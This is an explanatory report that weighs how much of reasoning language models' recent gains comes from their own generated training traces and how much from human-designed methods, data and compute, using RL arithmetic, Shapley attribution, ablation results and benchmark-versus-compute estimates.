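# How much of reasoning models' progress comes from their own output, and how much from human-designed methods, data and compute

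## What reasoning models are and where their gains could come from

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and every leading developer now offers them. Developers have the model write millions of traces and then train it on them, so it learns partly from its own output. Nobody has settled how much of the fast progress since 2024 comes from that output, and how much from the methods, problems, answer checks and computing power that people supply. The answer matters for forecasts because, if models improve mainly by learning from their own output, each better model could make the next one better with little further human help.

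### How developers make one

Training starts with pre-training, in which a neural network processes a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a base model, which is a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, because such questions usually come in lists in its training text.

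The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. For reasoning, each example contains a question, an expert trace and a final answer, and training raises the probability that the model produces exactly that sequence, token by token (*Native Reasoning Models*, 2026). A person or another model can write the trace. Many developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of its own answers, each labeled with the one people preferred.

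The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL). The model attempts a problem, and an automatic verifier, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a proof checker, determines whether the result is right. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. According to *Native Reasoning Models*, this training reinforces any reasoning trace that ends in a correct answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

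Real pipelines have more steps than this. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists six for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with a fully documented recipe: pre-training, a middle round of training, an extension to long documents, SFT on traces, preference tuning and finally RL.

The last ingredient is the compute used after training, when the model answers a question. The model can write a longer trace, or it can write many and pick among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high school students. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a scoring program to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. All three scores come from the same model, with more compute used per question each time.

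### One problem, one update

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its RL settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), along with part of a trace for the problem of finding the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* > 1.

Before training begins, people supply the problem and its answer, (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. They also write a template instructing the model to give its reasoning first and then its answer.

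The model now writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token with some randomness. The trace that DeepSeek printed squares both sides twice and arrives at *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + *a*² − *a* = 0. That equation has four real roots, but squaring introduced three that do not solve the original problem. An attempt that adds up all four gets 0, which is wrong, while one that tests each root against the original equation keeps only the valid root, which matches the answer key.

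A program compares each final answer with the key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek also rewards correct formatting, which does not matter for the example.) Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The learning rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, then grades each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update changes the model's weights to make traces with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from shifting the probability of a trace, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek used 32 problems per update, or 512 traces, and trained on each batch only once.

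If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect on the training update. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason, the Olmo 3 developers discarded problems that their model already solved too often.

The update is also similar to SFT. At the start of an update, GRPO's gradient for a trace is the SFT gradient multiplied by the trace's advantage. SFT gives every example a weight of one, while RL in this case gives the model's own successes a weight of +1.7 and its own failures a weight of −0.6.

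People supplied the problem, the answer key, the checking program and the learning rule, as well as most of the algebra, through the pre-training text. The model generated 16 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens each, which make up nearly all of the new training text by volume. But without the answer key, nothing would separate the 4 good traces from the 12 bad ones.

### Three things called synthetic data

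"Synthetic data" usually means training text that a machine wrote. In discussions of reasoning models, the phrase covers three different things, so people can easily misunderstand each other.

RL attempts are the traces in the example above. The model writes them, the verifier scores them, and the developer uses each one for only one update. DeepSeek's run of 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million attempts.

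Stored own traces are a model's reasoning traces that a developer saves, after filtering out the failures, and later uses for SFT on the same model or its successor. This is called self-distillation, and DeepSeek did it between two phases of RL.

Teacher traces come from a different model, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on traces from its large reasoning model.

From here on, "self-generated" covers a model's attempts during RL and its own stored traces, including traces from its direct predecessor at the same developer. It excludes traces from a teacher model, because a small model that copies a stronger one acquires an ability that already existed. Copying can close a gap quickly and cheaply, but it cannot explain how the strongest model surpassed all earlier ones.

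The share of training that counts as self-generated can range from none to all, depending on the definition. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone, with no SFT, so the self-generated share of its training after pre-training is zero if only stored traces count and 100% if RL attempts count too. A small model trained on R1's traces learns from machine-generated text, but none of that text is its own.

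Some gains are hard to assign to either the model's own output or human-designed inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1. V3 had therefore trained on reasoning traces from its own model family before the published RL run began, so comparing V3 with R1 leaves out any earlier gain from those traces. Compute budgets also combine the two. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, part of it only to find out which RL problems were too easy.

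### The gains to explain

OpenAI published o1's scores next to those of GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time. The figures below are for a single attempt per question, except the Codeforces rating, which comes from simulated programming contests with ten submissions per problem.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (school competition maths) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
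| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, Elo rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

OpenAI reports GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in its main text and 9.3% in its appendix, but this discrepancy is too small to matter given the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Scores rose sharply in maths and programming but barely in general knowledge, where there was less room to improve. Human raters preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in maths and coding but not on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest-compute setting, so its lead over GPT-4o comes from both training and longer thinking.

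One model could be a fluke, so the trend matters more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability. The first was its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The second was the time horizon compiled by METR, a research nonprofit, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The other two were an index of maths tests and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted the later data.

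Progress sped up on three of the four. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the trend on those three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on maths and programming, where a verifier is easy to build. That pattern is consistent with any explanation based on RL, whether the credit belongs to the models' own output or to human-designed methods, data and compute. The effect of RL also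 can't be isolated, because developers scaled up RL, started producing reasoning traces and used more compute for thinking at inference within the same few months.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in the Capabilities Index's trend at April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, and the break in METR's time horizon at October 2024. Estimated break points are imprecise, so the April date may mean little, but something other than reasoning models may already have begun to raise the trend.

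Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Capabilities Index at the end of 2026, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. GPT-4o scored about 129 and o1 about 143. Most of the argument has been about that gain of about 14 points, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 31 points higher than o1.

### The rival explanations

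In January 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen described what can be called the trace loop, in which a better model writes better traces, which are used to train a better model. On this view, much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for its successor, and serving paying customers was almost secondary. When o1 finds a right answer after a long search, its developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the short version. The next model then reaches that answer quickly and starts its own searches from there. The precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Gwern was inferring OpenAI's strategy from outside and allowed that o1-style training might turn out to be a one-time boost. The analogy with AlphaZero is also limited, because the rules of chess determine who won and most tasks outside maths and code have no such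 rules for judging an answer.

Compute is the most obvious explanation for the gains other than the model's own output. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes RL as the largest consumer of computing power after pre-training, and cites OpenAI's report that o3, the successor to o1, used ten times more compute both for RL and for thinking during use. But *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that generating the model's attempts takes most of the time and energy in RL. A developer who uses ten times more compute for RL is mostly generating more of the model's own text, so the resulting gains could be credited to either compute or the model's output.

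A third account credits human invention. In 2025 Epoch AI attributed o1 to "a major algorithmic innovation", because OpenAI had probably added little training compute to get it. Epoch estimated that the gain on some benchmarks was roughly what ten times more pre-training compute would have brought. But humans may no longer deserve all the credit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's capabilities now advance about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. In this research loop, better models help find better training methods. This can happen without any model learning from its own traces. Outsiders cannot check the details, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according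 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Others point to human-made data as a source of the gains. RL needs problems with trustworthy answers, which people have to write or at least collect. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a 2024 forum post, suggested that o1 might rely on a great deal of human labelling, which is slow to gather and hard to scale. The post also took AlphaZero as a sign that this reliance could end.

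The last explanation is that RL mostly draws out ability that the base model already had. Lu (2025) uses the language of this view in *On-Policy Distillation*, writing that pre-training teaches general capacities, including broad reasoning, and post-training "elicits" particular behaviour. The GRPO arithmetic gives the view some support, because the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, so RL can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds unaided. But this limit can move during training. After a thousand updates on problems it can sometimes solve, the model may solve one that it always failed before once in 16 attempts, and RL can then strengthen that solution too.

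## What it means to divide a gain between causes that work together

Each of these explanations is meant to account for part of the same gain, so comparing them requires a rule for dividing it. Economists have had one since the 1950s. They measure how much a country's output grew, subtract the part explained by growth in labour and machinery, and credit the rest to productivity. This remainder, called the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow, is calculated rather than observed directly.

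AI researchers do the same with training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) timed more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers as they worked, some with one of 13 language models and some with none. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali credited 56% of that gain to compute and 44% to "algorithmic progress", meaning the part that a model's release date predicted after controlling for compute. The 8% figure is barely statistically significant, so the 56/44 split is even less certain.

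### Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write capability as a function of two quantities multiplied together:

capability = *F*(*A* × *T*)

Here *T* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. Their product, *A* × *T*, is effective compute. For example, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold by that measure. If *A* and *T* each grow tenfold, effective compute grows a hundredfold, and on a logarithmic scale each contributes half of the increase.

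Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put single innovations on this scale. Take a model trained with compute *T* and measure its score, then measure the score of a model trained with the same compute plus the innovation. Next, estimate *T*′, the compute that the old recipe would need to match the better score. Then:

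compute-equivalent gain = *T*′ / *T*

A gain of 5 means that the innovation raised the score as much as five times the training compute would. The gain depends on the test as well as the innovation. Using other people's published results, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 from training on human examples and preferences when the test was following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests.

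The gain also depends on the size of the training run. *A* can rise because the same capability takes less compute, or because the same compute produces more capability, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. The two agree only if the innovation cuts compute by the same factor at every size of training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where the new recipe with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old recipe with compute *C*. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a lenient target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. These were very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, but the pattern means that measured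 software progress can rise simply because developers train bigger models.

The measured gain also depends on which old recipe is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but 0% a year relative to an ordinary transformer, over which their advantage is always twofold.

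### Method and data in one number

*A* absorbs everything except the quantity of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, make the problem visible in a formula for effective data:

*D*_eff = *D* × exp(*β*′ (*Y* − *Y*₀))

*D* is the amount of training text, *Y* the year, *Y*₀ a reference year and *β*′ the rate of progress. *D*_eff doubles if the text becomes twice as useful or if a method learns twice as much from the same text. Ho and colleagues say that their model cannot separate these two causes.

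Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that people underestimate the contribution of data in particular. In Millidge's view, a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's dataset would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, but probably nobody has trained one. Without that comparison, people credit the improvement to scale or clever methods.

Dividing the gain is harder still for reasoning models, because RL produces the traces it trains on, so the method and the data arrived together. Epoch AI estimates that o1 gained about as much as it would have from ten times more pre-training compute, but that single figure combines the effects of the learning rule, the traces and the human-made problems.

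Authors also classify the same text differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress and counts synthetic data as data. Merali counts better data as algorithmic progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, count good datasets and teacher models as company-specific technology. So one study's share for "algorithms" may include traces that another study credits to data.

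Some of the residual is uncounted compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually record only the small model's compute, so the contribution of the teacher's compute is counted as software progress. The same happens with self-generated traces if a developer reports the compute used for the final training run but not the compute used to generate the traces.

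### Four versions of one model

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researchers know what they changed. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to work out why an advertising campaign's results had changed. The model queries a database and must name the cause and, where it matters, the exact group of ads or customers affected. A simulator plants the cause, so a program can check the answer. The scores below are the share of attempts on 235 test cases that got everything right.

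| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| With SFT | 0.637 | 0.757 |

The whole gain is 0.757 − 0.159 = 0.598. We can divide it by adding one stage at a time to the untrained model. If SFT comes first, it adds 0.637 − 0.159 = 0.478, and RL adds the remaining 0.120. If RL comes first, it adds 0.434 − 0.159 = 0.275, and SFT adds the remaining 0.323.

| Order of counting | Credit to SFT | Credit to RL |
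|---|---|---|
| SFT first | 0.478 (80%) | 0.120 (20%) |
| RL first | 0.323 (54%) | 0.275 (46%) |
| Average of the two | 0.40 (67%) | 0.20 (33%) |

The order in which we count SFT and RL affects only how we divide the gain between them. The best model went through SFT and then RL, and Sun and colleagues report no model trained in the reverse order.

The orders disagree because the two stages overlap. If they were independent, the combined gain would equal the sum of the separate gains. The difference is the interaction:

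0.757 − 0.637 − 0.434 + 0.159 = −0.155

The combined gain from SFT and RL was 0.155 less than the sum of their separate gains. Part of this overlap arose because both stages taught the model to put its answers in a readable form, which it only needed to learn once. The untrained model gave a readable answer 53% of the time. RL alone raised that to 68%, and SFT raised it to 100%.

Sun and colleagues also rescored the same saved answers, without retraining any model, using a stricter program that rejected any answer that did not fully follow the required format. The untrained model's score fell to 0.140 and the RL-only model's to 0.317, while the other two models' scores did not change. The interaction shrank to −0.057, and RL's average share fell from 33% to 24%.

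Interactions of this kind also occur in pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but a model that combined all the improvements achieved a 7.9-fold reduction.

### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for dividing a joint payoff. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to banks' forecasts, where analysts replace old inputs with new ones in sequence and find that the sequence changes the explanation. The Shapley value takes every possible order, records what each ingredient adds at the moment it enters, and averages:

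share of ingredient *i* = average, over all orders, of (score with *i* and everything before it − score with only what came before it)

The shares always add up to the whole gain and don't depend on which ingredient is added first. With two ingredients, each gets its solo gain plus half the interaction, which is negative here, so SFT gets 0.478 − 0.0775, or about 0.40.

The Shapley shares don't show how much SFT and RL overlap. Two stages that added 0.40 and 0.20 in either order, with no interaction, would have the same shares, but dropping the weaker one would reduce the gain by 0.20, compared with 0.12 in TRACE.

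The shares also depend on the endpoints. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values because their formula is nonlinear, so its coefficients cannot be read as shares. They attribute about 19% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 to better efficiency and the rest to greater scale. For the gain from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, the efficiency share is about 7%. Mertens and colleagues also used Shapley values, to divide up the differences among 809 models released up to March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those from major developers, but it accounted for 88% when they broke down the score of the single best late model. All three figures can be right because they describe different comparisons.

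The share of credit that goes to self-generated traces depends on how finely the inputs are divided. In a simplified RL run where the model's attempts are useless without an answer key and the key is useless without attempts, the Shapley value assigns 50% of the gain to the model's own output and 50% to people. If the human inputs are instead listed separately as problems, answer key and learning rule, and the run fails if any of them is missing, each of the four inputs gets a quarter. The human share rises to 75%, although the training run hasn't changed. Listing six more indispensable human inputs would raise it to 90%. A percentage split between self-generated and human contributions therefore means little without the list of inputs behind it.

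### Which traces came from where

SFT often uses worked examples written by people, but those in TRACE came from Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. The researchers kept 1,200 of its solutions whose answers matched the planted cause, and they gave Claude hints on some hard cases. Much of the 0.478 is therefore ability that already existed in another company's model, so the TRACE result does not split into two-thirds human teaching and one-third self-improvement.

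The RL stage used 76,800 of the model's own attempts (300 updates with 32 problems each and 8 attempts per problem), or 64 for every teacher trace. Dividing credit by volume of text would give the model's own output nearly all of it, but dividing by gain gives the whole RL stage between 20% and 46%, depending on the order. That share also covers the simulator, the checking program and the reward that people designed.

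The gain from RL depended heavily on the reward. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for partly correct answers, and RL on that reward lowered the SFT model's score from 0.637 to 0.596, a drop small enough on 235 cases to be chance. When they added a bonus for getting everything right, RL raised the score to 0.757. The model wrote the same number of attempts in both runs, so the 0.161 difference comes from a term that a person added to the reward formula. But that term would have had no effect without attempts to score. The experiment divides the gain between training stages, and both stages mix human-designed inputs with machine-written text.

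### Needed, missed or worth increasing

Arguments about the split often run together three questions that have different answers.

One question is whether the gain needed a given ingredient. Reinforcement learning on maths problems relies on both the model's attempts and a way to check them, so both are necessary, but this doesn't determine how much of the gain to credit to each.

Another question is how much would be lost by removing the ingredient and keeping everything else. An ablation measures this by removing or swapping one part of a recipe. In TRACE, the finished model loses 0.120 without RL and 0.323 without SFT. These losses add up to 0.443, well below the total gain of 0.598, because each stage can partly make up for the other's absence.

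The remaining question is how much more capability would come from having more of the ingredient. Economists answer it with an elasticity, the percentage change in output for a 1% change in one input:

elasticity of *Y* to *X* = ∂log *Y* / ∂log *X*

An ingredient can be indispensable and still have an elasticity near zero. Suppose capability equals *H*^0.9 × *S*^0.1, where *H* is the supply of human-made problems and *S* the supply of self-generated traces. Both are necessary, because if either is zero, so is capability. Yet doubling *H* raises capability by 87%, while doubling *S* raises it by only 7%. The exponents are invented, and swapping them would make *S* the ingredient with the larger effect, but removing either one would still reduce capability to zero.

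Forecasts of runaway progress, often called takeoff models, need elasticities because they depend on how much the next model gains when better models increase the supply of one of its inputs. The elasticities along this cycle determine whether it can sustain its own acceleration. TRACE provides no elasticities, because nobody trained the model on 2,400 teacher traces or for 600 RL updates. After the 0.120 gain from RL, further updates might have added a lot or very little.

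Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an input separate from *A* and *T*, with its own elasticity, but they found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on it and say that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished. They also point out that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, and doubling every input would double the research it gets, then the fraction it spends on an input equals that input's elasticity. One could therefore infer from a budget what the company believes one more dollar of each input is worth. This is hard to apply to traces, even with access to the company's accounts, because money spent on generating them is also money spent on compute.

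### A full grid

To answer all of these questions, researchers would need to train a model for every combination of ingredients. The four that matter most here are the source of the traces (people, a stronger teacher or the model itself), the method (SFT, RL or both), the set of problems and the amount of compute. Three sources, three methods, two problem sets and three levels of compute would require 54 training runs, before repeating any to measure chance variation. Running every combination, as *HyperSHAP* (2025) does for the settings of a training run, reveals interactions that changing one ingredient at a time would miss. Testing several levels of compute, and several amounts of traces and problems, would show whether each gain grows or shrinks with scale.

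The closest experiment covers only pre-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven model recipes with seven bodies of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Adding a recipe effect to a text effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Even so, the yearly gain from better recipes alone was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.24, and the gain from better text alone to multiplying it by 1.51. Those figures multiply to 1.87, but the two improvements together gave 1.57. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of the compute of a leading model in 2024.

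For reasoning models, some cells of the grid would stay empty. In ordinary RL the model has to write the attempts itself, so no run combines RL with traces written by people. Researchers could get around this by training one model on attempts that another wrote, with the same rewards attached, but that is a different method. Self-generated traces also change along the grid's other dimensions. A model trained with more compute writes better traces, so two cells labelled "own traces" would contain different text. Using one fixed set of traces in every cell would solve this, but it would remove the trace loop, in which a better model writes better traces. Each cell also needs its own tuning. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings for an old recipe could shrink the apparent advantage of a new one.

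Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much easier approach to a similar problem, the balance between researchers and computing power. They would ask the managers of AI labs how much more progress their labs would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The same three questions would work for self-generated traces and human-made problems, and the people who run the training are best placed to answer them.

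## Estimates from public scores and training compute

Most published figures for the gain from reasoning, and for how fast AI software improves, come from comparing released models' scores on public tests with estimates of the compute used to train them. Outsiders rely on this comparison because they can't train 54 models to fill such a grid, and lab managers rarely answer questions like these in public.

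### What reasoning was worth in compute

The estimate that o1 gained about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have brought comes from Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who published it at Epoch AI in 2025. They took a family of models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and plotted each model's test score against its pre-training compute. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, through the points. In its simplest form the curve is:

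score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* (ln *C* − *b*)))

Here *C* is compute, *a* is the steepness of the curve, and *b* is the value of ln *C* at which a model scores 50%.

Next they picked a reasoning model and the ordinary model from which its developer had probably built it, such as o1 and GPT-4o. They read the curve backwards from o1's score to find *C*′, the compute at which an ordinary GPT model would do as well:

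ln *C*′ = *b* + (1/*a*) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′ divided by GPT-4o's actual compute. It was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Ho and Berg think reasoning models of that generation took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from, so the extra compute explains almost none of the gain.

They repeated the calculation on the hardest level of the MATH test and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME exam. They also repeated it with o1-preview, two settings of o1, and o3. Pairing o3 with GPT-4o was the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead. For Anthropic, they paired the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had described as its upgrade. Gains for the Claude pair ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10, and the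 GPT pairs gave broadly similar results. They left out other developers, which had released too few suitable models or had not disclosed enough about their compute.

The curve makes some of these estimates less reliable. OpenAI reports GPQA scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1. If GPT-4o is on the curve, a ninefold gain between those scores implies a steepness *a* of about 0.55. On the same curve, going from 95% to 98% would take nearly six times the compute. Three points near the top of a test therefore count for almost as much as 27 points in the middle, so a handful of faulty questions could change the estimate a lot. A very large gain may also correspond to a training run that nobody could do, because there isn't enough text.

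The estimate may also be too low. Later GPT models had better methods and data as well as more compute, but the curve plots their scores against compute alone. It therefore overstates how fast scores rise with compute and understates how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1.

The gain also varied by test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA. Across all the tests in Epoch AI's collection, Ho and Berg found that reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% and improved by more than five percentage points on most of the rest. They did little better than ordinary models at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. The small gain in fiction may be because a verifier for it is hard to build, but reasoning models also beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended answers. Most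 public tests have answers that a program can check, so their average probably overstates how much reasoning helps on other tasks.

### Training or longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with extended thinking on or off, which let Ho and Berg divide the gain. They attributed the improvement between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 with thinking off to training, and the further improvement with thinking on to longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. For a tenfold total gain, an even split on a logarithmic scale means a factor of about 3.2 from each, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

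But a model with thinking switched off can still reason in its visible answer. Claude 3.7 without extended thinking wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that this longer output undermines the even split, because some of the gain Ho and Berg credited to training came from the model writing more.

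Ord used the same data to divide the gain differently. He plotted Claude 3.7's score at each thinking budget against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. He extended the line back to the length of Claude 3.5's answers to estimate Claude 3.7's score at that length. The difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5's actual score is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the gain comes from longer thinking.

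| Test | Training, at equal length | Longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord accepts that an S-shaped curve would fit the AIME data better than a straight line, since scores can't exceed 100%. He found that training's share remained substantially smaller with any such curve. Ord divided percentage points, while Ho and Berg divided multiples of compute, so their splits could differ even if both were correct.

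The bigger problem is the order of counting, which also changed the split in TRACE. Ord counts training first, at the short length, and gives longer thinking whatever is left. But he also says that RL taught the model to use reasoning traces up to 30 times as long. If Claude 3.5 would have gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, counting length first gives training all 34 points on MATH, and the average of the two orders gives it 20 points, or 59%. If Claude 3.5 would have gained the same 28 points from extra length, training gets only 6 points in either order, or 18%. Training's share is probably between 18% and 59%, and measuring it would require forcing Claude 3.5 to write long traces.

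Training on self-generated traces can account only for gains from training. The text a model writes while answering a customer's question doesn't change its weights, though its developer can save that text and train a later model on it.

### What pre-training loss adds

Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. Two companies have since published figures that help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pre-training loss in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on RL, which comes later. If two models have the same loss but different scores, the difference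 should come from what happened after pre-training.

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news page oaoage, lists some of these figures beside AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. AECI's scale is close to that of Epoch AI's index. Each company measures loss on its own code, so loss figures can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
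| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude models | 140 |

The table supports Ho and Berg's choice of pairs, because GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5) and Claude 3.7 have nearly the same loss. o1's 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o therefore came from later training and longer thinking. GPT-4.5, an ordinary model with much better pre-training, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o.

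Claude 3.6 scored three points higher than Claude 3.5 with nearly the same loss and no extended thinking mode. Anthropic evidently improved its later training in ways unrelated to offering a reasoning model, and it may have done so again for Claude 3.7. Some of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to reasoning training could therefore come from such improvements.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pre-training as the source of a model's intelligence and the other methods as mostly "harnessing" it. This is close to the view that RL draws out ability the base model already had. o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, which shows how much harnessing can matter but not whether the base model already had the ability.

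RL also does not account for all the progress since 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the loss (log-perplexity). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Attributing all of 2026's progress to reasoning training would therefore count gains from better pre-training as gains from RL.

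In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared companies' best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index over time (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused both speed-ups and that Anthropic adopted it later. The prevailing explanation of Anthropic's speed-up, which nostalgebraist doubts, is that coding agents had begun to help with AI development. The timing fits both explanations, since coding agents were also becoming more useful by late 2025. Only the RL explanation links the speed-up to self-generated traces.

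### Yearly rates of software progress

The step to reasoning models happened once, but software progress is usually given as a yearly rate. This rate is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 3 from the text-prediction results of hundreds of language models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at about 6. Its method starts by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score, and then uses this relation:

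capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

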